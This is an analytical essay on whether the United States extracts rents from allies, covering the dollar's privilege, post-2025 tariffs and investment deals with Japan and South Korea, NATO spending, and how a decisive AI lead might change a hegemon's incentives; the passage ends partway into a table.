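In the 1960s the French finance minister Valéry Giscard d'Estaing complained that the dollar's central role gave the United States an "exorbitant privilege". Gourinchas and Rey (2022), in *Exorbitant Privilege and Exorbitant Duty*, use the phrase for the gap between the return Americans earn on their foreign assets and the return foreigners earn on American assets. They estimate this gap at 2 to 3 per cent a year between 1952 and 2015, with little change after the Bretton Woods system collapsed.

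The gap exists because Americans have tended to own foreign companies and shares, which are risky but profitable, while foreigners have held large amounts of safe American debt at low interest. Conversable Economist (2016), an economics blog, repeats Gourinchas's example of a country whose foreign assets and liabilities each equal a year's output. If the country earns 2 percentage points more on its assets than it pays on its liabilities, it can run a trade deficit of 2 per cent of output every year without going deeper into debt.

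In a crisis the gap reverses, because shares lose value and safe debt does not. Between late 2007 and early 2009, America's net foreign assets (what Americans own abroad minus what foreigners own in the United States) fell by about 20 per cent of GDP, with changes in asset prices accounting for about 14 points. They fell by about a further 18 per cent between late 2010 and mid-2012, during the euro crisis. Gourinchas and Rey call these losses the "exorbitant duty" and compare the arrangement to insurance, in which the United States collects a premium in normal years and pays out in bad ones.

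If assets and liabilities each equalled a year's output, an excess return of 2.5 per cent would make up a loss of 14 per cent in five to six years. The long-run average already includes both crises, so the United States earned more than it paid out. That alone doesn't show that it collected a rent, since an insurer also expects to make money for bearing risk. The economists Emmanuel Farhi and Matteo Maggiori interpret the excess return as a monopoly rent, which the United States can charge because few others supply safe assets. Gourinchas and Rey regard the two interpretations as complementary, and nobody has cleanly separated the insurance premium from the rent.

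The privilege may also have shrunk. Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2025), in *The End of Privilege*, found that America's net foreign assets had fallen to minus 60 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2023, mainly because American companies rose in value, which benefited their foreign shareholders as well as American ones. Nievas and Sodano (2024), in *Has the US exorbitant privilege become a rich world privilege?*, compared income from foreign assets, excluding price changes, across 216 economies. The richest fifth of countries now gain about 1 per cent of GDP a year from the gap in yields, at the expense of poorer ones. On that measure, several of the allies that Washington accuses of free riding share its privilege.

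Two political scientists had argued much earlier that the United States profited from leading. In *America's Global Advantage* (2010), Carla Norrlof argued that America's market, currency and military power reinforce one another. Foreigners who want access to the market and a safe place for their savings finance American deficits, so Americans can consume more than they produce. Michael Mastanduno's 2009 article *System Maker and Privilege Taker* argued that the United States built the postwar order and then used its position to make others bear the cost of economic adjustment. Allies that needed American protection had good reason to support the dollar. West Germany, for example, relied on American troops, and in 1967 its central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for gold.

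### Miran's case for payment

Stephen Miran, then chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, made the opposite case in April 2025. In *CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks* (Miran, 2025), he argued that the United States supplies the world with two public goods. One is a "security umbrella", and the other is the dollar and American government debt, which other countries use for trade and savings. A Chinese and a Brazilian company can do business in dollars even though neither country has a currency that the rest of the world trusts.

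Americans support the military protection of other countries through taxes and military service. Miran argues that supplying the world's reserve currency also burdens them, because foreign demand for dollars overvalues the currency and makes American goods expensive abroad. He blames this for much of the trade deficit and for the loss of more than a third of manufacturing jobs since their peak, though he accepts that the same demand has kept American borrowing costs low. He also argues that a country without enough factories will eventually be unable to defend anyone or keep investors' trust in its debt, so the United States can keep providing protection and a reserve currency only if other countries share the burden.

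Miran listed five ways other countries could contribute: accept American tariffs without retaliating, open their markets and buy more American goods, spend more on defence and on American weapons, build factories in the United States, or "simply write checks to Treasury".

Miran, a US official, is making the coercive version of the hegemonic stability argument. It is hard to tell whether the payments would stay within the limits of that version, because he estimated neither what the two goods cost nor what they are worth to other countries. Without those figures, there is no way to identify the point at which a fair share becomes extraction.

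His reason for expecting foreigners to bear the tariffs makes this worse. He said that countries with large trade surpluses cannot find other customers, whereas Americans can buy elsewhere or produce at home. By that logic, which also underlies the optimal tariff, Washington can collect most from countries with poor alternatives, even if they get very little from American protection. *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes proposals under which Bangladesh would face a tariff of up to 18 per cent. Japan and South Korea, where the United States keeps tens of thousands of troops, would face 15 per cent, though they have also promised investment.

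Some of the five payments also work against one another. A company that moves its factory to the United States no longer pays the tariff. Foreign investment in American factories raises the demand for dollars unless foreigners buy fewer other American assets, and Miran already considers that demand too high.

### Walt's predatory hegemon

*The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt, 2026) argues that Washington now uses its position to extract "concessions, tribute, and displays of deference" from both allies and adversaries. All great powers bargain hard with rivals, but a predatory hegemon, as Walt defines it, bargains just as hard with its partners and wants to gain more than they do from every deal.

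A predatory hegemon, in Walt's sense, will turn down a larger gain for itself if its partner would gain even more. Suppose the leader gains 3 and an ally loses 1 under one deal, while the leader gains 4 and the ally gains 6 under another. Walt's predator would choose the first deal, while Olson's stationary bandit, who cares only about his own income, would choose the second. Predation in this sense refers to what the leader wants, and extraction refers to what others lose, so a predatory leader that bargains badly might still leave its allies better off than they would be without it.

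Walt contrasts the present with two earlier periods. During the Cold War, he writes, the United States was a benevolent hegemon toward its close allies because it thought their prosperity helped to contain the Soviet Union. It could still treat them harshly, as in 1956, when Eisenhower opposed the British, French and Israeli attack on Egypt. After the Soviet collapse it became careless and wilful, but directed its hostility at declared adversaries. Walt describes American conduct in the Cold War more favourably than Mastanduno does, although both acknowledge that Washington used its power over its allies.

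Walt's evidence for the change includes demands unrelated to any shared good. In July 2025 Trump imposed a 40 per cent tariff on Brazil to try to win a pardon for its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Some governments received favours instead. The US Treasury gave Argentina a 20 billion dollar currency swap line in October 2025, which Walt attributes to President Javier Milei's expressed admiration for Trump.

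Walt concedes that the policy may work for a time but expects it to fail. China now accounts for about 15 per cent of world goods exports and the United States for 8 per cent, so other countries have an alternative trading partner. Threats to withdraw military protection lose their force if Washington never acts on them, and acting on them would end the dependence that made them useful. The bargains are also hard to enforce. China never bought all the American goods it promised to buy in a 2020 agreement, and the administration opened an investigation only in October 2025. With dozens of separate deals to monitor, Walt expects other governments to promise concessions and then quietly break those promises.

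### Free riding and reciprocity

The administration's defenders can draw on one of the best-known results in the economics of alliances. In 1966 Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argued that free riding leaves the largest member of an alliance with a disproportionate share of its cost, and they found that richer NATO members devoted a larger share of their income to defence. The pattern was still visible in 2014, when only three of NATO's 28 members spent at least 2 per cent of GDP on defence, although American presidents of both parties had asked the others for more.

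On this view, the United States has tried benevolence, and its allies responded by spending the money on other things. Threatening them into paying can be justified even in terms of their own interests if the United States could otherwise no longer afford its role. Gourinchas and Rey's model offers some support for this fear in finance. As the hegemon shrinks relative to the world, its losses in a crisis grow relative to its own economy, and investors might come to doubt that it can bear them.

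The other half of the defence is reciprocity, which the conservative analyst Oren Cass considers the essence of Trump's approach. America's market was more open than many of its partners' markets, and some of those partners subsidise their exporters. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the newest tariffs are a response to "industrial strategies built on targeting manufacturing, wage and labor suppression" and other distortions.

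Reciprocity explains some of the tariffs much better than others. It fits China, which subsidises industry on a very large scale. But the 14 economies that Greer's office found at fault in November 2026 include Singapore, which charges almost no tariffs and has usually bought more goods from the United States than it sells there. They also include South Korea, which had removed nearly all its duties on American industrial goods under a trade agreement in force since 2012. Greer's office can point to subsidies and other practices in both countries, but a tariff on nearly all of a country's goods is a poorly targeted response to them.

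### The tariffs after the Supreme Court's ruling

Trump first based most of his tariffs on a 1977 emergency-powers law, known as IEEPA. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the law does not allow a president to impose tariffs, which are a form of tax and therefore a matter for Congress. The administration has since rebuilt them under other laws. MLT Aikins' *Who Holds The Power?* (2026), a Canadian law firm's guide, and later reports give this position in early December 2026:

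| Legal basis | Tariff | Position |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | 10 per cent or more on most countries from 2025 | Supreme Court struck it down; refunds under way |
| Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 | 10 per cent worldwide from February 2026 | Expired in July; trade court had ruled against it in May; appeal pending |
| Section 301 of the same act, on forced labour | 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 economies since July 2026 | In force; court heard a challenge on 30 September |
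| Section 301, on excess industrial capacity | 15 to 35 per cent on 14 economies | Proposed on 25 November; hearing on 25 January 2027 |
| Section 232 of a 1962 law, on national security | Steel, aluminium, cars and other products | In force |

The latest proposals would mostly restore the old rates. According to Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026), the proposals include the forced-labour tariffs already in place, so they would add 2.5 to 8 percentage points for most of the countries concerned.

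The ruling protected American importers much more than foreign governments. National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (2026) reports that the government estimated it would owe about 166 billion dollars in refunds to more than 330,000 importers. Arab News' *US companies sue for $31 billion in tariff refunds* reports that the government had accepted claims for 130.94 billion dollars by 24 November. Foreign governments that had promised investment to escape the unlawful tariffs received no refund, and most of them could still face lawful tariffs.

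Importers pay the tariffs, but foreign exporters may bear part of the cost by cutting their prices. Walt thinks Americans bear most of it. *The Supreme Court Blocked Trump's Tariffs* (2026), an article on Balls and Strikes, a site that campaigns against the Court's conservatives, cites the Tax Foundation's estimate that the 2025 tariffs cost the average household about $1,000. Miran, however, argues that China paid for the 2018 and 2019 tariffs through a weaker currency. The economists Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that exporters hardly lowered their prices in 2018, so American buyers bore nearly the whole cost. But they compared taxed goods with untaxed ones, a method that could miss a fall in the currency that made all Chinese goods cheaper.

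If Americans bear most of the cost of a tariff, it collects little from abroad. Foreign producers still lose sales, so the tariff hurts both sides and is useful mainly as a threat. The bargains that countries struck to avoid it are therefore a better test of whether the United States is extracting rents.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan agreed in July 2025 to invest 550 billion dollars in the United States in return for a general tariff of 15 per cent instead of the 25 per cent Trump had threatened. УНН's *Япония вложит $550 млрд в США в обмен на более низкие пошлины* (2026), a report from a Ukrainian news agency, describes the next package of projects as centred on AI and chips. The American president chooses the projects. Japan may decline to fund one, but the United States may then raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The two countries split the income equally until Japan has recovered an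 agreed sum, after which the United States receives 90 per cent.

The pledge costs Japan much less than the sum pledged, because Japan is lending and investing the money and should get most of it back. The cost is the return Japan gives up. Once the whole sum is invested, Japan loses 5.5 billion dollars a year for each percentage point by which the projects pay less than it could earn elsewhere. The United States imports roughly 150 billion dollars of Japanese goods a year, so a tariff of 15 per cent instead of 25 saves at most about 15 billion a year. Japan is therefore better off than under the threatened tariff if it gives up less than about 2.7 percentage points of return.

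Japan is worse off on both counts than it was in 2024, when most of its goods entered the United States at low tariff rates, including 2.5 per cent on cars. Washington created the benefit it was selling by threatening to take away access that Japan already had.

Whether the bargain is extractive depends on how much the alliance is worth to Japan. If Japan bore the whole rise in tariffs, from about 2 to 15 per cent, it would lose 19.5 billion dollars a year. If it also earned 3 percentage points less on the investment, it would lose 36 billion in total. Without American protection, Japan might have to spend at least another 1 per cent of its output on defence, or 40 billion dollars a year out of about 4 trillion. On these rough assumptions, the United States is taking most of what its protection is worth to Japan, and a slightly worse return would make the bargain extractive. If replacing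 the alliance would cost 2 per cent of output, or 80 billion, the protection is worth more than twice what Japan gives up.

The money also does little for the alliance. Japan already pays about 1.4 billion dollars a year toward American bases on its territory, which is payment for a shared good. An American factory that Japan finances may strengthen the United States, and so indirectly its defence of Japan, but most of the benefit stays in the United States, and that part of the payment is better described as a rent.

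South Korea promised $350 billion, including $150 billion for shipbuilding. Its government feared that sending the other $200 billion abroad quickly would drain its foreign reserves and cause a currency crisis. It asked for a swap line and did not get one, but it won a limit of $20 billion a year on the cash payments. It also got a lower tariff and, for its security, American support for building nuclear-powered submarines. Shipyards are closer to a shared good than most of the projects, since the American navy needs ships and has trouble building them.

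Neither Japan nor South Korea could easily refuse, because both depend on American forces against China and North Korea and sell many cars in the United States. The penalty for disappointing Washington is now partly explicit. According to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026), the November proposals would raise Japan's tariff rate from 15 to 20 per cent, and South Korea's from 15 to 25, if American officials judged their commitments unsatisfactory. *Japan Voices Regret over Planned New U.S. Tariffs* (2026) reports that the Japanese government had to respond to a new tariff plan sixteen months after making its bargain.

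### NATO's spending target

NATO's members agreed at The Hague in June 2025 to spend 5 per cent of GDP on security by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent is for core defence and the rest is for related purposes, such as infrastructure. A country with a 1 trillion dollar economy that now spends 2 per cent on core defence would have to raise that spending from 20 billion dollars a year to at least 35 billion.

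| | What the ally gives | What it receives | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 550 billion dollars of investment on terms that favour the United States | A tariff of 15 per cent instead of 25 | Higher tariffs and more doubt about American protection |
| South Korea | 350 billion dollars, with a yearly limit on cash | The same tariff, and support for nuclear-powered submarines | Higher tariffs and more doubt about American protection |
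| European allies and Canada | Higher defence spending, mostly on their own forces | Stronger joint defence and a better chance of keeping American support | More doubt about American protection; tariff threats against Spain |

The NATO target is the clearest case of sharing the cost of a public good. The allies keep the money and spend it on forces that protect them and their neighbours. Some of it buys American weapons, which brings income to the United States and makes the buyers dependent on American spare parts and software. Walt argues that spending was rising before Trump's re-election and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine did at least as much as Trump to raise it. That weakens Trump's claim to credit, but it also makes the spending look less like extraction, since the allies had their own reasons for it.

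Spain was able to refuse to raise its military spending to 5 per cent of GDP. Its government said it could meet its military commitments for 2.1 per cent. Trump threatened to punish Spain through trade, which is difficult because the European Union negotiates trade for all its members.

A leader interested only in rents would hardly want this target, because allies that can defend themselves have a better alternative to American protection and can resist demands for investment or lower tariffs. Walt argues that Trump's real aim is economic concessions, and notes that tariffs make it harder for allies to afford more defence. But the government's defence policy also weakens its bargaining position on trade. The most likely explanation is that officials disagree about what they want from allies, or have not considered the conflict between the two policies.

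### Are others leaving?

Walt's prediction of failure depends on how quickly other countries can find alternatives to the United States. India's prime minister attended a summit in China with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin soon after American tariffs on Indian goods reached 50 per cent. Canada aims to double its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade. The European Union has signed trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur. These are mostly agreements and targets, and Walt himself says that changing suppliers and customers is slow and costly. Until trade figures show a large shift, these steps are evidence only that governments want to depend less on the United States.

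A slow response gives an impatient leader time to extract rents. Brazil refused to pardon Bolsonaro, and Trump lifted some of the tariffs on Brazilian goods in November 2025 after they raised American food prices. But he imposed a new 25 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods in July 2026, and that November his administration proposed extending duties to Brazilian aircraft and some Brazilian sugar.

China has the best alternatives of any American trading partner, and it controls most of the world's supply of refined rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Even so, the November proposals would set its tariff rate at up to 20 per cent on top of about 25 per cent from Trump's first term, or at up to 40 per cent if a truce due to expire on 10 January 2027 collapsed. But China has been able to bargain over what each side gives up. The two governments are using a joint Board of Trade to discuss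 tariff cuts on about 30 billion dollars of Chinese goods, which the proposals exempt.

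## How would a decisive AI lead change a leading power's incentives?

China can bargain with the United States because American manufacturers need its rare earths, and smaller countries can turn to China if Washington demands too much. A decisive AI lead could weaken both protections. A state with such a lead would be so far ahead in artificial intelligence that other states, even together, could not match or resist it for years.

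This is a stricter standard than having the best models or being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. A country that reached AGI six months before its rivals would have a decisive lead only if it could use those months to keep them behind.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The American lead is large in computing power and much smaller in the quality of models. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. This measures the computing power available to train and run AI. American developers produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese developers 15 and European ones three.

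The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. A few months earlier, it had estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months. Both estimates rely on test scores, which may miss differences in practical use.

Open models matter to weaker states because a government with its own chips can keep using a downloaded model after a dispute with Washington. Foreign users of a model that runs on American servers lose access as soon as the supplier cuts them off, and they cannot stockpile the model's answers in advance.

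A lead of several months is far from decisive, but the American government wants a larger one. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and describes the administration's policies as groundwork for American "AI dominance".

### How a short lead might last

Technological leads have usually faded as other countries copied them. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, asks when an AI lead would grow instead. The model has a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a bloc. Let x be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, and z its advantage in deployment, meaning how widely its economy uses AI. Once the initial head start has ended, and if neither chips nor capital are scarce,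 the two gaps change like this:

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

A negative λ means the follower is catching up. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use.

If better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, the lead grows by itself. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

A lead can also grow without one if each gap widens the other strongly enough. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about 20 per cent a year if the other had no effect on it. The lead still grows if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z, which is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead eventually grows by about 10 per cent a year. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

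Scarce chips slow the feedback loop between AI use, learning and income, but they may give the leader another advantage. The leader can spend its higher income on chips and data centres that the follower cannot afford, learn from the additional use, and reinvest the extra income.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The leader's initial advantage lasted between three months and two years. Averaged over all the runs, the results were:

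| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The two sides move back toward equality | 21% |
| The gap tends to widen but stays below a hundredfold | 28% |
| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher after 20 years. A longer head start and faster investment both made extreme gaps more common. The share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 39 per cent with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62 per cent with a two-year head start and fast investment.

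An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Among the rest, reinvestment in chips drove the gap in 80 runs, and the flywheel alone drove it in two.

These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of values Sytsma allowed. The simulations drew λₓ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Sytsma based the upper limit on the pace of software progress, which already adds about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. Automated research might make it four times as fast, an increase of 4.2. Sytsma then assumed that half of this increase matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying, which gives about 0.5. No observation supports the last assumption, and a smaller fraction would slow the divergence proportionally.

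The ranges for β and ρ run from 0 to 1, also without direct evidence. Their average product is 0.25, while the strongest catch-up Sytsma allowed gives a λₓλ_z of only 0.11. The model therefore helps identify what could make a lead last, but it does not show that one probably will. It also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, and it leaves out alliances and AI systems that escape control. Sytsma stresses that economic dominance would give a state the capacity to act against others, which is distinct from the intention to do so.

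### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from a research organisation, considers a leader that gains dominance without attacking anyone. Growth today is limited partly by the number of workers, but if machines can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more workers. Its growth rate may then rise with the size of its economy. Forethought illustrates this with a formula in which Y₀ is a country's initial output and c sets the pace:

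Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − cY₀t)

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60 and everyone else together has 40. With c at 0.001, the leader grows by 6 per cent a year at first and the others by 4 per cent:

| Year | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output before year 17, so it can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth.

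When countries trade freely, their growth is more like that of a single economy, so a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could raise the US share to about 70 per cent, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. But by Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain produced only about 9 per cent of world output in 1870. Britain's rise shows how fast a small share can grow, so it is only weak evidence that one country could come to produce most of the world's output.

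The United States and its allies already have more than half of the world economy. But a coalition that outgrew the rest of the world would create a new danger for its own weaker members. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25.

Forethought considers copying the most serious objection. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on American training techniques, and buyers can take a robot apart to see how it works. American AI would also be most valuable when combined with foreign workers and factories. German workers might use American AI to learn how to build better robots with German machines, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, Washington would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make. Forethought thinks that would require a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a group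 of allies against authoritarian states or by a small group that had seized power.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected much less copying once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets and human spies would have no jobs from which to steal them. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. The argument applies better to stolen research than to products that foreigners buy and examine.

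### Eight possible outcomes

Both growth models begin with a leader and track whether it stays ahead. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) consider a wider set of possibilities in another RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They developed eight scenarios from published work and tested them in 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts.

| Effect | Several actors develop AGI | One actor develops AGI |
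|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the United States | A coalition of democracies leads | The United States is dominant, as in the 1990s |
| Strengthens its adversaries | A second cold war | China gains the advantage |
| Weakens both | A "wild frontier" | An "AGI coup" |
| Development stops | Several developers halt | A single leading project halts |

Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for the size of their effects, so we can't judge how likely each one is by counting them. But the scenarios show how much we have to assume to expect a decisive American lead. Even when one actor develops AGI, that actor may be China, the project may stop, or the technology may weaken every state. Only two of the eight scenarios, one led by the United States and one by China, clearly give a single state the kind of lead this section considers.

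### Would the leader still need other countries?

In *Rogue Superpower*, the political scientist Michael Beckley (2020) predicted that automation would make the United States less generous. He expected a country that was neither isolationist nor interested in leading a liberal order. American firms would use machines to bring production home, so the country would need fewer foreign workers and suppliers. Armed drones would reduce its need for allies, because stopping an invasion is easier than holding territory. According to *Rogue Superpower*, one aircraft carrier costs as much as 6,500 stealth drones.

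Beckley argues from history that the United States behaved this way before it needed other countries. By the 1880s it had the world's richest economy, abundant resources and no major threat nearby. It kept some of the world's highest tariffs and avoided alliances. It began paying for an alliance after 1945, when the Soviet Union threatened the industrial regions of Europe and Asia.

That history supports a link between self-sufficiency and a lack of interest in leading. The claim about automation is a forecast, and Beckley's two main trends, ageing and automation, partly work against each other. He expected ageing to weaken China, which he projected would lose 225 million people aged 20 to 49. But machines that replace workers would help an ageing country most, and China has automated quickly. It installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International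 Federation of Robotics.

Beckley (2025) argues in *The Age of American Unilateralism* that the rogue superpower has begun to emerge with President Trump's tariffs. The tariffs came before AI had made the United States self-sufficient, so they are weak evidence that automation is causing the shift.

Automation could also make other countries more valuable to the leader for a time. If AI does mental work cheaply but cannot yet replace factories and manual workers, the leader gains by combining its AI with other countries' factories and workers, as in Forethought's German example. The leader would need them less only once machines could also do the physical work at home.

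### Fewer alternatives and cheaper threats

Weaker states can resist a leader's demands if they have another supplier. Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to specialise in some part of AI, such as chips, energy or data centres. Segal warns that they may never catch up if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves and development continues to need enormous amounts of capital and computing power.

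How much a leader could charge depends on how easily buyers can switch, and a good open model would make switching easier. Suppose American companies supplied 75 per cent of a country's imported AI services and then withheld them. By the formula that Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger used for other imports, the price of imported AI services would rise to about 1.3 times its previous level if AI were as easy to replace as ordinary goods, and to nearly six times if it were as hard to replace as finance. Nobody has measured which comparison is closer.

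AI might also reduce the cost of making other states comply. Automated systems could check far more shipments and payments than officials can, which would make it harder for states to evade quietly, as Walt expects them to. In the illustrative model from the discussion of provision and extraction, a leader whose enforcement costs use up half of what it collects takes 10 per cent of foreign output. If those costs fall to a tenth, it takes about 28 per cent. That drop in costs is an assumption, and the states under pressure could use AI to hide their evasion.

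A decisive lead would make promises of restraint harder to believe as well. In the earlier payment example, the leader gained by taking 2 a year instead of 6 because the country could otherwise leave. If the country could never build a usable alternative, the leader could take 6 every year and, however patient, would have no financial reason to keep its word. It would also have less reason to accept rules as insurance against its own decline, the motive Ikenberry emphasised.

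### Losing the rival

A leader that no longer feared a rival would have less reason to keep its allies prosperous, and its allies would have no other power to turn to. Suppose, in the illustrative model, that the rival's defeat reduces m, the leader's gain from each unit of foreign output, from 0.6 to 0.4, and k, the ease of withdrawal, from 2 to 1. A leader that had been paying other states 5 per cent of their output would then take 30 per cent of it.

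History only partly supports this prediction. NATO expanded and China joined the World Trade Organization even after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. *Rogue Superpower* acknowledges that the American-led order kept growing, although public support for it was weakening. The United States still gained a great deal from foreign trade in those years, so losing its rival changed only one of the conditions.

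The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is another imperfect comparison. The United States did not use it to demand payments from its allies, and it began Marshall aid during this period. But it had few bombs at first, and a large Soviet army stood in Europe. The episode shows that a government can leave a great military advantage largely unused when it has a rival to worry about.

### What the changes could add up to

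The illustrative model shows which changes matter most. It starts with a leader that takes 30 per cent of the foreign output within its reach:

| Change | k | m | Share taken | What others keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 0.49 |
| The leader gains less from foreign economies | 1 | 0.1 | 45% | 0.30 |
| Others have fewer alternatives | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 95% | 0.03 |
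| Others have fewer alternatives, but the leader gains more from them | 0.5 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.28 |

With these numbers, losing their alternatives harms other states more than becoming less useful to the leader does. If withdrawal becomes half as easy, the leader takes 60 per cent even when it gains twice as much from foreign economies as before. It would take nothing only if m reached 2.

The direction of the change is more believable than its size. The 95 per cent figure is not a realistic forecast, because it implies that people would go on producing more than half of their former output while keeping a twentieth of it. Many would stop working or resist, which would push k back up.

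### Why a dominant leader might not extract

A large enough leader may get most of what it wants without threats, as in the alignment model of Broner and colleagues. Foreign governments might adopt the technical standards of a state with far better AI because they would lose too much trade by refusing. This argument is stronger for rules than for money, since the hegemon in that model never asks other states for money.

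Great wealth would also let the leader be generous at little cost to itself. If two blocs with equal populations ended up with Sytsma's hundredfold income gap, the leader could double the follower's income by giving away 1 per cent of its own.

However, richer countries have not reliably given away a larger share of their income. American development aid fell from about half of 1 per cent of national income in 1960 to about a quarter of 1 per cent in 2023, though Americans had become much richer. A dominant leader could therefore afford to be generous and still give little.

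The same arithmetic makes extraction less rewarding. If the leader seized everything the follower produced, its own income would rise by only 1 per cent, so a government that wanted money would have little reason to do it, particularly if enforcement were expensive. The leader might still want land, minerals, military bases or political obedience. Wealth alone would not satisfy Walt's predatory hegemon, which cares about gaining more than its partner. With a gap this large, the leader's political aims would probably matter more than the income it could collect.

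### What the leader cannot make at home

An AI leader would still depend on other countries for some time. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. The leader would also need China's refined rare earths. Data centres need large amounts of electricity, which gives countries with spare energy something to offer.

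Forethought suggests that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, so it could bargain from a strong position by threatening to stop trading. It might also replace its suppliers gradually, without its own output falling.

Current evidence supports the suppliers' side of this argument, because chipmaking machines and mineral refineries take years to copy. The claim that AI would soon replace them is a prediction. But suppliers are also vulnerable. ASML uses American components, and the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China under American pressure. A supplier protects its country from extraction only if that country's government can withstand the consequences of withholding the supplier's products.

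### Acting before the lead is complete

Other states might try to stop a leader while they still could. According to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the race between the United States and China is likely to intensify as AGI comes closer. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller argue that expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage is dangerous because it drives an all-out race.

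Suppose a rival expects to lose 50 if the leader becomes dominant, and could prevent that with an embargo or an attack in which it would lose 30. It gains by acting if it thinks the chance of dominance is above 60 per cent. If the leader could credibly limit the rival's loss from dominance to 20, the rival would have no reason to act. An ambitious leader therefore has an incentive to share some benefits early, while others can still stop it, but they have reason to doubt that the sharing would continue.

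Sytsma's simulations suggest that waiting hurts the follower. In one set, the follower restricted the leader's progress and chip supply after the leader's income reached five times the follower's. Without an intelligence explosion, the strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs that would otherwise have reached one. With an intelligence explosion, they prevented it in only 12 per cent, or about 25 per cent if the follower acted early. In practice, only states that control something the leader needs could impose such restrictions.

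### A state or a company?

Private companies, not the government, build the leading American models. Segal compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies also understand their systems better than regulators do and could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content.

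A single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though Forethought does not rule it out. The company would need a monopoly on advanced AI and more than half of the world's physical capital, which Forethought puts at about $400 trillion. If its machines doubled every month, a company starting with $1 trillion would reach $512 trillion in nine months. But Forethought estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, so $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in the same nine months. Forethought considers faster doubling more plausible after a software intelligence explosion. The government would also have strong security reasons to intervene.

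Well before that point, competition between companies would affect who gains from AI. In the German example, a single American supplier could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If several suppliers competed, German manufacturers might keep most of the gains instead. The United States could then lead in AI without collecting much rent from it, unless its government limited competition or taxed the sales.

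Companies and governments may also want different things from foreign customers. A company that sells AI abroad wants a reputation for reliable service, while a government may want to threaten to cut the service off to win political concessions. The company bears the lost sales. Segal warns that politicising this relationship could make other countries distrust American technology and encourage them to look for alternatives.

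The Chinese Communist Party has clearer control over its country's technology companies because it sets their long-term strategy, even though their interests sometimes differ from the state's. In the United States, it is still unsettled whether the government or the companies control AI. After a dispute with Anthropic, a leading AI company, over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

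## Which benefits of AI could a leading power share, and on what terms?

A country that leads in AI can withhold most of AI's benefits from other countries. Its companies can keep a model secret or close a customer's account, and its government can stop a shipment of chips. The main exception is safety, because preventing an AI accident large enough to cross borders would protect other countries whether or not they had helped.

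| Benefit | Can the leader exclude others? | Does one user leave less for the rest? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
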